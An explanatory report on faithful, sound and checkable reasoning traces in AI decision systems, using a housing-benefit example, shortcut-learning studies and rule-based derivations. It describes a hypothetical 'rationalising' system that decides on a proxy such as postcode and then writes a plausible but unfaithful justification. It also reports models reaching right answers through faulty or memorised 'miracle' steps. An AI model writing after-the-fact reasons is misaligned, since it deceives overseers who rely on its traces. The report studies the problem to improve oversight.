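# Traceable reasoning in AI decision systems and the delegation of oversight

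## What it means to trace a decision to its reasons

Traceable reasoning is an approach to building AI decision systems in which every decision comes with a trace, a record of how the system got from the evidence to the outcome. Traces take several forms. A rule-based program can list the rules it applied. A language model, a program trained to produce text, can write out its working on the way to an answer, which researchers call its chain of thought. A team can also split a task into smaller ones and keep the result of each, or try to reconstruct the computation inside a neural network, the learned arithmetic that most current AI systems run on.

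Organisations want traces so that the system can do the work while people stay in charge of its quality. A record of reasons seems to offer this, but whether it does depends on the kind of record. A small example shows how differently a system can reach the same decision.

### One approval, three routes

A housing office pays a benefit to any household of three that earns less than 2,000 a month. A household of three with an income of 1,800 applies, and the system correctly approves the claim. The system could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

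The system could apply the rule, in which case it reads the household size, looks up the limit for three people, compares 1,800 with 2,000 and approves.

The system could ignore the household's income and use its postcode as a stand-in for low income. It would then approve the application because most past applicants from that postcode qualified.

Or the system could decide based on the postcode and then write a justification: household of three, income 1,800, limit 2,000, approved. We can call this the rationalising system, because it produces reasons for a decision it has already made. A caseworker who opens the file will find exactly the text that the rule system would have left.

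### Correct, sound and faithful

An answer is correct if the household is entitled to the money. A trace is sound if every step in it follows from the evidence, the rules and the earlier steps. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Each of these properties can occur without the other two, as the last three rows show, although people tend to expect them together.

| What the system did | What the trace contains | Correct answer | Sound trace | Faithful trace |
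|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | Income 1,800, limit 2,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Used the postcode | The postcode | yes | no | yes |
| Used the postcode, then wrote a justification | Income 1,800, limit 2,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Used the postcode, then wrote a faulty justification | Income 1,800, limit for a household of five | yes | no | no |
| Used the postcode, then wrote a justification; a clerk had typed 1,800 for a true income of 2,300 | Income 1,800, limit 2,000 | no | yes | no |
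| Used the postcode for a household earning 2,600 | The postcode | no | no | yes |

Soundness concerns the steps of the reasoning. The clerk's typing error is in the evidence the system starts from, so the system can take every step correctly and still pay the wrong family.

Only the rule system is right for the right reasons, meaning that the considerations that produced its correct answer support that answer. This would be true even if it kept no trace, but then no outside observer could tell.

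Much of the research literature uses "valid" for what this report calls "sound". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls for steps that are correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Checking them can mean redoing the arithmetic or replaying the calls an AI agent made to other programs. The paper criticizes scoring final answers alone because such scores cannot distinguish a system that builds correct steps from one that exploits a shortcut. Judging or training a system on its steps, instead of only on its final results, is called process supervision.

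A model can score well on answers while producing many invalid reasoning traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school maths problems whose every step a program can verify. On problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On deeper problems, invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of correct answers at depth 15, 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. Training on clean traces still improved accuracy on the unfamiliar problems, so writing steps can help a model reach an answer even when the steps don't justify it. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reported a much larger mismatch in small language models. On one set of questions, 71.5% of cases combined a correct answer with an incorrect trace, while 22.6% had both correct. These figures come from test beds and are weak evidence of how often a large commercial model would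 do the same.

Faithfulness is harder to assess. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also point out that people can't rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds, importantly for the rationalising system, that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, because the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning.

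The caseworker can't tell the rule system from the rationalising system by reading more closely, because both produce identical text. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as what each system decides when the income changes but the postcode stays the same.

Real systems are also messier than the table. If a system bases a decision mostly on income and slightly on postcode, but writes only about income, its trace is partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that nobody would ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and asked researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or type of input. That work is unfinished. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions,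 and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Why linked records are not enough

Software engineers used the term "traceability" for part of this long before language models. ISO, IEC and IEEE jointly publish standard 12207 on how organisations build and maintain software. Its current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), came out in April. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established among two or more logical ...". The definition applies especially to entities that precede and follow one another, such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks.

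In the housing office example, the application links to an income field, the income field to the rule about households of three, and the rule to the approval, so traceability is excellent. It is just as good for the rationalising system, and would be just as good if the income field held 2,300 and the system had approved the application anyway. A link establishes that two records belong together, but not whether one is a good reason for the other.

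ISO/IEC/IEEE's dictionary of terms, *Systems and software engineering* (2017), also gives a more demanding definition of traceability, as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". Azarang objects that no tools check for this. Azarang therefore distinguishes provenance (where a thing came from) and traceability (how things relate) from justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step), which is the only one of the three whose check can reject a step.

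Azarang studies promotions, in which an organisation moves an AI system from one environment to another, such as from testing to live use. In the case that prompted the work, a delivery pipeline authorised a promotion based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field. The one identifier that survived was the same for two different releases, so none of the records could establish which system the tests had examined. Azarang would require that the deployed software be the software the team evaluated, with the same model, instructions, tools and settings; that the evidence come from that configuration and not from a predecessor; and that someone entitled to give approval have done so, in the right order relative to the evidence.

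This matters for the housing office, which may have tested one version of its system in March and be running another in April. Azarang graded the documentation of 47 software delivery and AI platforms and found none whose default records include a fingerprint computed from the whole configuration, though 16 of the 27 AI platforms do keep fixed version numbers. Azarang concedes that documentation may not match how a platform behaves. The check can establish that an approval came after the tests, but not whether the approver thought about them. Justifying an individual benefit decision also requires showing that the evidence and the rules support it.

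*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for AI agents that hand work to each other. In the paper, traceability means being able to reconstruct who started the work, which agent delegated to which, and who opened which data. Auditability means that an independent reviewer can use that reconstruction to decide whether each step was permitted at the time.

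Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that to support such a judgement, a record should state the condition under which each consequential choice would have gone the other way, in a form a third party can test. For the housing claim, that condition is easy to state: refuse at 2,000 or more. Lumbroso admits that the rationalising system could write the same sentence, but replies that a third party could test an invented condition and might find it false, which is impossible if the record gives no condition.

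### Running the work and answering for its quality

Operational control is the authority to make and carry out individual decisions, such as approving a claim and paying a household. Quality control is the authority to set the standards, inspect decisions, correct them and withdraw permission. The housing office can hand operational control to software and leave quality control with its staff, and a trace would have to support that arrangement.

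*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a similar distinction between control and oversight. Control, in their sense, is operational and acts before or during the system's work, such as a programmed cap on payments or a rule that no claim can proceed until a caseworker decides it. Oversight works at the level of policy or after the event, through appeals and reviews of past approvals, for example. It can detect and repair failures, but it can prevent them only through some form of control. Quality control as defined above is mostly oversight, but it includes a little control because withdrawing permission has no effect unless someone can stop the system.

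Whether oversight is part of a system or separate from it depends on how people define the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad items. One can call this an automated process plus separate oversight, or a single system with a human in the loop. They leave that choice to management but insist on a clear account of what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose. In their view, having a human in the loop proves very little, because oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and a person whose job is to tick a box may not have it.

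Lumbroso argues that someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve it, and that several coding agents ask users to approve commands they have no realistic way to assess in the time available. Lumbroso also describes a better arrangement, in which AI systems built a whole mobile application. Lumbroso knew what the app had to let people do but none of the programming involved. The systems gave a reason for each implementation choice, along with screenshots. Lumbroso could verify whether the app served its purpose, and could read and challenge the reasons for the programming choices, but needed someone else to verify them. This is one practitioner's own account, with no comparison case, but it is a fair picture of delegated operation, including the part that the person in charge could not check.

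### What a designer would want

Verifiability is how easily and reliably a checker can establish that a decision is justified. A checker is any person, program or model that examines a trace for faults. A caseworker with a payslip and the table of limits can check the rule system's decision in about a minute. The postcode system's trace is just as short, but it doesn't help the caseworker show that the family qualifies.

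Reliability is how consistently a system meets its standard across repeated runs, cases and conditions. Repeating the same answer isn't enough. The postcode system may give the same application the same answer every time, and most of its answers may be right until richer tenants move into the area and it keeps approving everybody.

Extensibility is how easily a system takes on new rules, knowledge or tasks without losing the assurance already gained. If the council later raises the limit to 2,100 or adds a deduction for childcare, someone can edit a line in the rule system and re-run the old checks. The postcode system never contained a limit, so it has no line to edit, and retraining it on new cases could change decisions that staff had already examined.

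### A chain of four conditions

The case for letting a system run the work on the strength of its traces needs all of the following to hold:

1. A trace exists.
2. The trace is faithful.
3. A checker can find its faults.
4. Authority depends on what the checks show.

A missing trace causes harm even when humans make the decisions. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion differed by race even when risk scores were identical. Judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only in aggregate, in a later econometric study.

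Faithfulness is the condition most open to dispute. The rationalising system's trace is good enough for the family earning 1,800, because anyone with the payslip and the rule can confirm that the family is entitled, however the software produced the trace. Such a record is a certificate if an independent program can confirm the answer by checking it. But a family with the same postcode and an income of 2,600 may well get the benefit too, and if nobody opens its file, the error will go unnoticed. A reviewer learns nothing about that risk from a run of good-looking traces in other files. An office that checks a certificate for every decision can therefore do without faithfulness, but one that delegates by checking a sample and trusting the rest cannot.

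Finding faults depends on the checker as much as on the trace. Monitorability is how well a given checker can detect a given property of a system's behaviour from what the checker is shown. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose staff read every trace from the rationalising system and have no other evidence. Coverage is 100%, but however carefully they read, their detection rate for reliance on the postcode is zero, so the product is also zero.

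The last condition concerns institutions more than software. If the housing office discovers that postcodes are driving approvals, someone must have the power to suspend automatic approvals until the system's developers fix the fault, and must be willing to use that power while the backlog of claims grows.

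## Right answers reached for the wrong reasons

People usually test a decision system by running it on past cases with known answers and counting how often it agrees. The score is good evidence of whether the system answers correctly, but it reveals little about the system's reasons, because a bad reason can select almost the same cases as a good one.

Machine learning models often reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a set of examples, and the model can reduce its errors by using any feature that accompanies the right answer in those examples, even if the feature has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Researchers call reliance on such unrelated features shortcut learning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions an image network that recognises monkeys well but may label a monkey holding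 a guitar as a human, because the guitars in its training pictures mostly appeared with people.

### The postcode system before and after rents change

Suppose the housing office tests the postcode system on 1,000 past claims. The postcode and the income rule lead to the same decision in 97% of them, so the system gets 970 right. Then rents change, people move, and the two agree on only 70% of new claims. Now suppose a second system applies the income rule but misreads some payslips, so 3% of its decisions are wrong.

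| System | Past claims | The same past claims, re-run after rents change | New claims after rents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the income rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Applies the income rule, misreads some payslips | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Uses the postcode | 97% | 97% | 70% |

The two imperfect systems score the same on past claims, so the office can't use that score to choose between them. Re-running the old test later doesn't help, because the old claims haven't changed and the postcode still fits 97% of them. A bigger test of the same kind would only measure the 97% more precisely. The drop in accuracy appears only on new claims, and only if someone works out the right decision for each one from the payslip.

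Testing the systems only on the 30 of the 1,000 past claims where postcode and income lead to different decisions would help tell them apart. The postcode system scores zero on those claims, while the system that misreads payslips should still score about 97%. But the office can only pick out those claims if it already suspects that a system is using postcode.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores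 0.5.) The team nevertheless chose logistic regression.

A rule from a different program put the team off using the network. That program was less accurate than the network, but people could read the rules it learned, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide who could stay at home, it would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

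This is worse than the postcode case because the dangerous rule improved the model's accuracy score. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated asthmatics as low risk predicted their risk of death correctly. Correcting the rule would probably have lowered the score.

The team could have fixed the asthma rule, for instance by removing asthma from the network's inputs, but nobody could read the network to see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example: if pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective too. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single number that someone could change.

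Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to a dataset from the project, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. They trained a model that adds up separate contributions from 46 features and a few pairs of features, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect the cause is the same. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for a common blood test, presumably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. A missing result is a good predictor as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way.

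### A test made of the shortcut's failures

McCoy and colleagues tested language models in the way the housing office could use its 30 awkward claims. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The word-matching shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

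The models in the study were trained on MNLI, which contains 392,702 sentence pairs. Where the word-matching shortcut applies in MNLI, it gives the right answer 2,158 times and the wrong one 261 times, so a model that relies on it is right 89% of the time. McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate a new test, HANS, with 30,000 pairs covering word matching and two narrower shortcuts. The shortcut being tested gives the right answer in half the pairs.

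BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS it scored 95% to 99% where the shortcuts work and 4% to 16% where they fail, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Three linguists who had never heard of the project averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs, so the pairs weren't impossibly hard.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs of the same kinds, and its HANS scores rose to 100% in every category. Although the model had gone from almost always wrong to always right on a whole class of sentences, its score on the standard MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

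Even then, it's not clear that BERT had learned the right reasons. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training. BERT had originally scored 100% on passive sentences where the implication holds. That score fell to 0% after extra training in which the only passive sentences were ones where the implication doesn't hold. The researchers suspect that BERT had swapped one shortcut for another, and now treated any passive sentence as a sign that the answer was no.

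### Training a model away from a known shortcut

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the training objective rather than adding counterexamples to the data. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images the shade was random. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Without the squares, the same network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. The shortcut raised the training score, as shortcuts did with the pneumonia models.

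Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one pixel changed slightly. A person marks the pixels that ought not to matter, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them. The quantity to minimise is

$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

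Here $n$ runs over images, $k$ over the possible digits and $d$ over pixels. The first term rewards right answers. In it, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ shows digit $k$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to that digit. The second term penalizes the model for relying on irrelevant pixels, where $x_{nd}$ is the brightness of a pixel and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small, and the two $\lambda$s set how much these two penalties count. When the grey squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

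To penalise a wrong reason, someone has to know which reason is wrong. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, penalising each for relying on whatever the earlier ones relied on, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits, one extra round was enough. But a grey square is easy to spot, and they concede that it gets difficult to mark inputs that individually mean nothing to a person. They also warn against choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out cases, because those cases may contain the same misleading feature.

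### How often language models get there by faulty steps

BERT and the digit network output only a label. When a model also writes a chain of thought, researchers can count how many of its correct answers come with a bad step. Most maths benchmarks, however, score only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that this doesn't suit a subject that has valued proof since Euclid.

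The count needs careful reading, because a faulty step may be a slip that had no effect on the answer.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models to maths problems of increasing difficulty. People with doctoral-level training in the subject then looked for the earliest faulty step in each solution.

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers examined | With a faulty step | Share |
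|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

As problems get harder, a right answer becomes weaker evidence of sound reasoning. The exact figures are less certain than they look, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three annotators couldn't agree.

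Later studies report very different rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three small models and classed the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers as flawed, depending on the model. On the GSM8K problem set, its rates ran from 44% to 63%, while Zheng and colleagues found 3.5%. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain a gap that size. The newer paper counts a trace as flawed if it falls below 0.8 on the paper's own reasoning score, and that cut-off probably accounts for most of the gap.

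*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drops in score when the reasoning is judged along with the answer. It gave 29 models 200 new olympiad-level inequalities and used other language models to judge the steps. OpenAI's o1 answered 62.5% of the problems correctly, but only 8.0% with steps that passed every judge. Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% to 6.0%, and o3 from 37.0% to 21.0%. These models are now old. The standard was also strict, since the most common fault was a gap in the argument, which may be an omission rather than an error. About half the problems asked only which of six options correctly relates two expressions, so a model could guess the answer without being close to a proof.

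In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the faulty reasoning behind right answers into six kinds. A model may check a few cases and declare a general rule, or divide by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero. It may assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral, make an error that happens not to affect the answer, or get the right number by coincidence, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The sixth kind is the miracle step, where the right answer appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

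Miracle steps seem to come from memorised answers. Mang and colleagues asked their small model for answers without any working. The right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where it had produced miracle steps, against 63% of those where its working had other faults. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. If the model is recalling answers, it is behaving much like the rationalising system. Training that rewards only final answers would reinforce this behaviour, which is one argument for process supervision.

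They also tested stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had solved only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through unsound reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through unsound reasoning. Because they chose the problems to provoke unsound reasoning, these figures don't show how often it occurs in general.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent numbers because it assesses whether each error mattered. It covers 79 very hard physics questions, each answered once by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model corrected the error or made it in an approach it later dropped. Another seven had errors in side remarks, seven had calculation slips that didn't affect the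 result, and only two had errors that undermined the argument for the answer.

One of those two was about a violin. It asked, among other things, whether one of the instrument's resonance frequencies goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass, so the model was right by luck.

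Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24. Still, the study suggests that a headline figure for "correct answers with faulty steps" can greatly overstate how many answers were reached for the wrong reasons.

When the task is to write a proof, the answer can't be separated from the reasoning. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs from five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In mathematical analysis, the average grade was about 0.88 out of 1, but many proofs scored near 0.75, the grade for a plausible argument with a few subtle but fatal gaps.

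There is less evidence outside maths and physics. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' answers to one exam question. Both explanations are fluent and equally long, but one contains a false anatomical fact that leads to the wrong answer. The paper describes this as typical of the errors it found. An ordinary accuracy score catches this kind of error, but the paper doesn't report how often bad reasoning leads to a correct diagnosis.

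The only measurement for law is indirect. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check 437 reasoning traces against the texts that the models were reasoning from, some of which came from law school and business school admission tests. Among traces with at least one step that the text didn't support, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. Someone who checked only the answers would therefore have passed about half of the badly reasoned traces, though this figure doesn't show what share of all right answers were badly reasoned. The sample was also harder than normal, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which language-model judges had disagreed, and admission tests are very different from legal cases.

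### When outcomes are enough

In the physics study, 22 of the 24 errors were harmless. Someone could conclude from this that the steps aren't worth checking, and that a system can be judged by its answers if they keep coming out right.

For some decisions this is correct. Suppose a caseworker at the housing office takes 20 new claims every week and works out each one from the payslip. While the postcode agrees with the income rule 97% of the time, a little over half of the weekly samples will contain no errors. After the rents change, a sample will contain six errors on average, and fewer than one in a thousand will contain none. The office would know within a week that something had gone wrong, without knowing that postcodes were involved. It would have paid some of the wrong people in the meantime, but most of that money can be recovered. When outcomes arrive quickly, in large numbers and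 under conditions that change slowly, regular fresh checks provide much of what people want from a trace.

Which reasons are right also depends on what the decision is for. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and asthmatics are less likely to die under that care. The model needs repair only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets the care.

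That example shows that the decision mustn't distort the record of outcomes. Pneumonia outcomes are quick and plentiful, but the past ones reflected intensive care, and any new ones would have been deaths among patients the hospital had sent home. The housing office has a milder version of the problem. If the system wrongly refuses a family and the family doesn't appeal, the file closes and the refusal looks correct.

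Grading a model by its final answers also requires a correct answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and judged the official answer to 16 of them wrong or physically defective, so a model with sound reasoning would have lost marks on those questions.

Outcomes are a poor test of long-range forecasts because they arrive too late and too few of them are independent. Suppose a council uses a system to predict housing need in twenty years and builds accordingly. By the time the outcome is known, the houses are built and the system is no longer in use. Forecasting for fifty districts at once doesn't supply fifty independent outcomes, because one recession could make all the forecasts wrong together. When the decision is due, people can examine only the argument for the forecast, and even a sound argument may lead to a wrong forecast.

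Rare and severe cases are hard to judge by outcomes, even when results come in quickly. Suppose that among 10,000 claims a year, ten come from families about to lose their homes, and the system gets one in ten of these wrong. That is about one error a year, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Even if the office looks at the ten urgent claims separately, it has a 35% chance of seeing no error in a given year. To show with 95% confidence that the system gets fewer than one urgent claim in a thousand wrong, the office would need about 3,000 urgent claims without an error, which at ten a year would take 300 years.

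## Rule-based derivations and machine-checked certificates

If its system records which rules it applied and to which facts, the housing office can check each decision against the rules on the day it comes out, rather than wait 300 years to learn whether the system handles urgent claims properly. Rule-based programs have kept such records since the 1970s.

### From facts to an approval

A rule-based system starts with a set of facts and uses rules to derive new ones. Here are the housing office's rules as logic, where the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and":

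$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{(R1)}\quad & \text{limit}(h,m)\leftarrow \text{size}(h,n)\wedge \text{table}(n,m)\\
\text{(R2)}\quad & \text{lowincome}(h)\leftarrow \text{income}(h,y)\wedge \text{limit}(h,m)\wedge y<m\\
\text{(R3)}\quad & \text{approve}(h)\leftarrow \text{applied}(h)\wedge \text{lowincome}(h)
\end{aligned}
$$

R1 looks up the income limit $m$ for household $h$ in the council's table, using the household's size $n$. R2 classes the household as low-income if its income $y$ is below $m$. R3 approves any low-income household that has applied.

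Suppose the Ash household has applied, has three members and earns 1,800, and the table gives a limit of 2,000 for three people. At first only R1 has all its conditions met, and it adds the fact that Ash's limit is 2,000. R2 can now run, and because 1,800 is less than 2,000 it adds that Ash has a low income. R3 then adds the approval. No rule can add anything more, so the program stops. (Many systems work backwards instead, from the question "should we approve Ash?" to the facts that would settle it, and arrive at the same derivation.)

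The record of this run is a derivation tree, with the conclusion at the top and the support for each line indented beneath it:

- Approve Ash, by R3, because
  - Ash applied (fact)
  - Ash has a low income, by R2, because
    - Ash earns 1,800 (fact)
    - Ash's limit is 2,000, by R1, because
      - Ash has three members (fact)
      - the table gives 2,000 for three people (fact)
    - 1,800 is less than 2,000 (arithmetic)

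This trace is faithful because it shows the steps the program carried out. The rationalising system could print the same tree, so the office has to know which kind of program it is running.

A refusal takes more work to justify than an approval, because an approval needs only one successful route through the rules, while a refusal needs every route to fail. If the council adds a separate rule for families about to lose their homes, the justification for a refusal has to show that this rule fails too. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes s(CASP), a reasoning program that justifies both kinds of answer. It returns the successful derivation for a yes and a derivation of the opposite for a no. It also distinguishes failing to prove something from proving it false. A family with no payslip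 on file and a family whose payslip shows 2,300 would both go without the money, but for different reasons, and only the first can fix the problem by sending in a document.

### Why checking is usually cheaper than finding

To check the Ash tree, a caseworker or a small program takes each line in turn, looks up the rule it names and confirms that the rule's conditions appear beneath that line. The work grows with the size of the tree, regardless of how many other rules the office has. Whoever builds the tree may have to try rules that don't help reach the conclusion. If ten rules could apply at each of six steps, there are a million possible sequences, but checking one of them takes six look-ups.

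In *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, Adam Chlipala uses a tax return to illustrate the difference between finding an answer and checking it. Finding the best way to file could involve exploring many parts of the tax code that turn out to be irrelevant, but an auditor needs only the few provisions the return relies on.

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, give a mathematical example that they developed in a dialogue with a language model. The direct way to confirm that $N = 474{,}397{,}531$ is prime is to try dividing it by every number from 2 to 21,780. The model instead supplied a Pratt certificate, which consists of the factorisation $N-1 = 2\times3\times5\times251^3$ and a number $a = 46{,}305{,}020$ such that

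$$a^{N-1}\equiv 1 \pmod N,\qquad a^{(N-1)/p}\not\equiv 1 \pmod N \quad\text{for } p=2,3,5,251$$

Here $\equiv 1 \pmod N$ means "leaves remainder 1 after division by $N$". Together the conditions show that the powers of $a$ pass through $N-1$ different remainders before repeating. None of those remainders can share a factor with $N$. Since there are only $N-1$ nonzero remainders, no positive number smaller than $N$ shares a factor with it, so $N$ is prime. With repeated squaring, the check takes fewer than 300 multiplications.

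It doesn't matter how the model found $a$, or whether its account of finding it was honest.

Checking a derivation tree isn't always much faster than finding one. For the three housing rules, both take about the same time. Some true statements also have only enormous proofs, which take a long time even to check.

### What MYCIN could explain and what it couldn't

MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It worked backwards from a possible diagnosis and prompted the doctor for facts when a rule required them.

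When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the condition that the answer would settle. A second WHY displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. HOW moved through the derivation tree in the opposite direction. The doctor picked a conclusion, and MYCIN listed the rules that had produced it. In the housing office, if the system asks how many people live with Ash, WHY would display R1 and a second WHY would display R2. After the approval, HOW would display R3.

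William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that important knowledge was missing from them. His best-known example, from 1983, is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. For a seven-year-old patient, a trace shows that the rule fired because of the patient's age. It doesn't include the reason for the rule, which is that the drug builds up in growing teeth and bones and stains the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection is a greater danger to the child than stained teeth.

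Clancey also found unstated knowledge in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before considering alcoholism. This order kept the system from asking doctors whether a small child drank, but the rule did not record that purpose.

William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Translating the code into English could show a doctor that the program lowered the dose when the patient's calcium was high, but not why, because the programmer hadn't written the reason into the code. Swartout instead wrote down the medical facts and principles first, then had a second program generate the adviser from them and record which principle led to which part. The new adviser's explanations could then include the reason for the lower dose, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more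 likely.

These criticisms matter because a trace can be logically sound even when it relies on a bad rule. If someone had added the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, HOW would have displayed it accurately, and every step would have followed from the rules. Azarang's distinction between traceability and justifiability applies to the rule as much as to the decision.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical rule language and uses it to select potentially harmful genetic variants. One set of rules reduces 5,628,753 variants in a public dataset to 55. The rules run in a fixed order and the first match decides, so the trace for any variant is a simple list of tests. For one variant in the OBSCN gene, the condensed trace lists thirteen tests that didn't apply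 and a fourteenth that selected it.

Each rule also carries labels for the kind of evidence it should use, such as clinical evidence or population genetics, and a program checks the labels before the rules run on any data. In one example, an AI system improves accuracy by replacing a test based on clinical evidence with one based on a computer prediction. The check rejects the change because the new test uses the wrong kind of evidence. This check would have helped with the postcode system, where the same fault went unnoticed because the system scored highly on past claims.

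But the check passes a rule as long as at least one variable matches each label, so a housing rule labelled "income evidence" could test income and postcode together and still pass. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this lenient version because a strict one would reject too many legitimate rules, and they haven't yet implemented a way to forbid particular variables. The check also doesn't cover thresholds. The trace printed in their paper rejects variants with a frequency of 1% or more, while the code for the same step rejects only those above 1%, and the check would accept either version.

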